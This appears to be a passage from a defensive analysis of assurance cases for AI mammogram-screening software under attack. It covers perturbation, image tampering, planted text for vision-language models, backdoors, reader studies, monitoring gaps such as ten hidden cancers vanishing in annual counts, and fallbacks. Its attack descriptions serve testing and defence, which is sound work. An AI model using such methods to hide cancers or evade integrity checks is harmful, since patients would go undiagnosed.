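The classifiers in the 2018 experiment correctly classified about 90% of unaltered images and none of those altered by a white-box perturbation. The hospital therefore cannot tell from a high score on ordinary mammograms whether the 10% limit holds.

Average accuracy would also not reveal a problem once the software was in use. If attackers altered one mammogram in 100,000 and the software misread every altered one, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points.

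FDA makes a related distinction in its 2026 cybersecurity guidance. A manufacturer may decide not to fix a defect found in ordinary software testing because its effect is small or unlikely, but the same defect may need fixing in security testing because someone could exploit it deliberately.

The case still needs accuracy on unmanipulated images as a baseline. The 5% miss rate and the 1,048 flags both come from tests on ordinary mammograms, and those tests should cover the hospital's own scanners and patients.

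### Evidence for each kind of alteration

**Faint perturbation.** Someone who perturbs only the copy sent to the software leaves the radiologists' copy intact. If the attack works, one radiologist reads the mammogram and sees a reassuring score. Assume that this radiologist finds 60% of such cancers, so the chance of a miss rises from 5% to 40%. If s is the share of attacks that succeed, the claim requires

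0.05 + 0.35s ≤ 0.10

which means that at most one attack in seven may succeed.

To show this, the maker has to attack the version it sells, including its resizing steps, threshold and any detector. The testers need full access to the model and should design attacks to beat its defences. They should count women rather than images, because a cancer often appears in more than one view. Suppose they attack 300 archived cancers that the software normally flags, and hide 30. The attack success rate is 10%, and they can be 95% confident that the rate among similar women is below about 13%, which is within the limit. If they hid 40, the measured rate would be 13%, but the upper bound would be about 17%, so the evidence would not be sufficient.

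This kind of confidence covers the choice of patients but not the choice of attack. A better attack published a year later might hide half of the same 300 cancers. The report therefore has to list the attacks the testers tried and how much computing time they used, and some of the testers should come from outside the company.

The testers also have to raise healthy women's scores. In this hospital, a false flag sends a mammogram to a second radiologist, so the main harm is lost time. An intruder who raised every score would add 8,952 readings a year, or 81%. Some false flags would also lead to needless further tests, because radiologists give weight to the score. The maker should report errors in both directions at the same threshold. Otherwise it could lower the threshold to make cancers harder to hide, without reporting the extra false alarms.

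**Content tampering.** If someone removes a tumour from a mammogram before it reaches the archive, the software and the radiologists all get an image without the tumour, so a more robust model would not help. If they always miss the tumour, the chance of a miss rises from 5% to 100%, and the hospital can let through at most one attempt in 19.

The evidence has to come from tests of the hospital's systems. Testers would alter scans at each link between the scanner and the software, and record whether the software rejected them. They should try deleting the signature, moving a genuine scan into another woman's record, and substituting the same woman's scan from two years earlier. The older scan has a valid signature and may show no cancer, so the software has to check that the date and examination number match the current appointment. A list of the attacks that worked is more informative here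 than a success rate, because an attacker who finds one can probably use it every time.

**Planted text.** Most mammogram software does not follow written instructions, but it may have learned to associate certain labels with cancer. The maker can test this by adding and removing labels on images and checking whether the scores change. If the product includes a vision-language model, testers also need to plant false statements in the image, the metadata and any patient notes the model receives.

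To attack a mammogram by changing the scene, a patient would have to place something in the X-ray beam while a radiographer positioned her breast, and few patients would want to hide their own cancer. The manufacturer can test the system with objects that appear by accident, such as skin markers, and otherwise rely on the argument that attackers have little access to the scene. That argument would not work for a phone app, because a transparent sticker can stay on the lens unnoticed.

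Tests on altered images would also probably miss a backdoor, because the testers would have to include its trigger by chance. To guard against backdoors, the maker needs records of where each training scan came from and hashes that show whether any scan has changed since.

### Testing the radiologists

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one radiologist finds 60% of the cancers the software has wrongly cleared. The table shows how the highest tolerable success rate changes with that percentage.

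| Cancers found after a successful attack | Chance of a miss | Attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 1 in 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 in 7 |
| 30% | 70% | 1 in 13 |
| None (tampering) | 100% | 1 in 19 |

Only a reader study can replace the assumption with a measurement. Radiologists who work with the product would read mammograms, some with correct scores and some with false ones, without knowing which were false. Some of the cancers should be subtle, because a reassuring score is most likely to change a decision in those cases. Most of the women should be healthy, as in the screening programme, because radiologists are more likely to miss cancers when they are rare.

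The hospital might gain more from changing how radiologists work than from making the model more robust. It could hide the model's score until each radiologist had recorded an opinion, and not tell them whether a colleague would also read the mammogram. Hiding the score would not protect against tampering, but if the two changes raised detection from 60% to 85%, the claim would hold even if half of the perturbations worked. The experiments on automation bias suggest that hiding the score should help, but the size of the improvement is a guess.

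### Monitoring

FDA's draft guidance on AI suggests monitoring for changes in patients, shifts in the input data and corruption of the data before it reaches the model. The agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Counting the mammograms that the software flags would reveal a crude attack. In a week with 200 mammograms, it normally flags about 21. If an intruder lowered every score, the count would drop to almost zero, and the hospital could read that week's mammograms again. But if an intruder hid ten cancers over a year, the annual count would fall from 1,048 to 1,038, which would be hard to notice because chance alone typically moves it by about 30.

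Comparing the software's outputs with radiologists' reports can reveal some smaller attacks. ACR's Assess-AI registry, which DI Europe describes in the same article, measures how often they agree and lets a hospital review the disagreements. A perturbation that misled only the software would appear as a disagreement, but tampering that also misled the radiologist would count as agreement. In May 2026, the registry's uses included breast density but not breast cancer detection.

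A hospital could learn more by rerunning the stored mammogram of a woman who turns out to have cancer through the same version of the software that originally read it. If the new score differs clearly from the logged one, something changed the image on its way to the software or the score on its way back. The hospital would need to keep its logs, and the maker would need to keep old versions available. This check would not detect tampering before the archive stored the image.

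### A fallback when tampering is suspected

When an integrity check fails, the software should not show a score. Two radiologists should read a copy of the mammogram from a source the hospital trusts, such as the scanner, or the hospital should repeat the mammogram. This is manageable for one woman, but if the hospital suspects the whole archive, two people have to read everything, which takes 81% more readings than usual. An intruder could also trigger the fallback to cause that disruption.

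A written plan is weak evidence that the hospital can cope. In a rehearsal, staff could measure how long they took to switch over and how quickly a backlog built up. Hospitals could also run covert tests, as airports do, by sending altered images of invented patients through the system without warning staff.

The 1% limit on disruption restricts which detectors the hospital can use. A screening mammogram usually consists of four images. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and its errors are independent, it interrupts the reading for nearly 4% of women, or almost 400 a year. To stay within the limit, a detector can flag only about 0.25% of clean images.

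### Why updates reopen the case

Retraining changes a model's weights, so the old attack results no longer apply to it. Perturbations calculated for the previous version may fail on the new one even if it is still vulnerable, so testers have to calculate new ones. Changes outside the model, such as a new scanner, different image compression or a different threshold, could also alter the attack's success rate. A change in how the score is displayed to radiologists could alter the share of cancers they find.

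US makers can plan for some of this. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance, covers changes that a maker plans in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes what the maker will modify and how it will assess the changes. The maker could include attack tests in that assessment and commit not to release any version on which more than one attack in seven succeeds.

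The EU's transition rule could discourage makers from fixing vulnerable models. If retraining an old product to resist attacks counts as a significant design change, the product would have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The case can also weaken even if nothing in the hospital has changed, because attackers' methods improve. The FDA recommends that manufacturers repeat security tests at regular intervals after release, for example once a year.

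### Who can supply the evidence

FDA calls device cybersecurity a shared responsibility, and no single organisation could complete this case. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Evidence | Maker | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | Runs them on each version, with outside testers | Asks for the results before buying | Sets the limit and reviews the methods |
| Error rates in both directions | Measures them on archived images | Checks the clean rates on its own scanners | Requires both at the same threshold |
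| Image integrity | Makes the software refuse unsigned or altered images | Signs scans, manages the keys and tests each link | Could make verification a condition of approval |
| Reader study | Pays for it before sale | Provides radiologists and tests its own workflow | Reviews the choice of cases |
| Monitoring | Provides logs and keeps old versions | Follows up cancers and repeats the scoring | Collects reports from many hospitals |
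| Fallback | Makes the software withhold its score | Provides staff and rehearses | Checks that the instructions are realistic |

Image integrity is the item that organisations are most likely to leave to one another, because scanners have to sign the images and the software has to check the signatures. The FDA reviews the software before sale, but each hospital connects it to its own scanners and archive.

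A manufacturer might try to pass the problem to hospitals by telling them to use the software only on a secure network. The FDA recommends that manufacturers who leave a risk to users describe it in detail and consider testing whether users can manage it. Yaben and colleagues' count of open imaging servers suggests that many users could not manage this one.

Hospitals cannot run white-box tests themselves, because makers rarely give customers the model. They could still compare products if the FDA included attack results in the summaries it already publishes for most authorised devices. A success rate and a general description of the method would be enough, and would not show anyone how to carry out the attack.

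### Whether ordinary errors should come first

A hospital with a limited budget could object that attackers matter much less than ordinary mistakes. Nolte and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data shift. Data shift occurs when new patients or scanners differ from those in the training data. It is routine, whereas nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an adversarial attack in a working hospital.

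The numbers in the example support the objection. If a new scanner lowered the software's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, three more cancers a year would go to a single radiologist with a reassuring score. To do the same harm, perturbations would have to make the software miss cancer in three women every year at this hospital. The five-point drop is an assumption, but a hospital can measure its own drop and make the same comparison.

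The objection is even stronger against adversarial training, which can do more harm through lost accuracy than the attacks would, as the earlier calculation showed. Across 200 such hospitals, losing one percentage point of sensitivity would leave another 120 cancers a year unflagged. Makers should therefore use adversarial training by default only if the loss is close to zero or the training also reduces ordinary errors, as it did on degraded images in Mouton and colleagues' tests.

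Most of the other evidence is useful for dealing with ordinary errors as well as deliberate manipulation. A reader study with false scores measures how well radiologists catch software errors, whatever the cause. The logs and repeated scoring can reveal a faulty update, and the fallback is useful in a power cut or a ransomware attack. Hashes expose accidental corruption as well as tampering, and restricting access to an archive also protects it against data theft. A hospital that put ordinary errors first would still have good reasons to pay for much of this.

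The remaining measures are attack tests and signatures. The maker pays for attack tests once per version and can spread the cost over all its customers, so they need not reduce a hospital's monitoring budget. Signatures cost the hospital more, especially if it has older scanners. It could reasonably wait to add them until it replaces those scanners, provided it first closes the easy routes into its archive and admits that its assurance case against tampering is incomplete.

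Manufacturers have less reason to wait, because one working attack method could spread quickly. Every hospital with the same version of a product has the same weakness, whereas data shift usually affects hospitals differently. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers show how their systems would withstand an attack that could harm many patients. After a first confirmed case, hospitals would have to decide within days whether to switch the software off, and a manufacturer that had never attacked its own product could not tell them how exposed they were.
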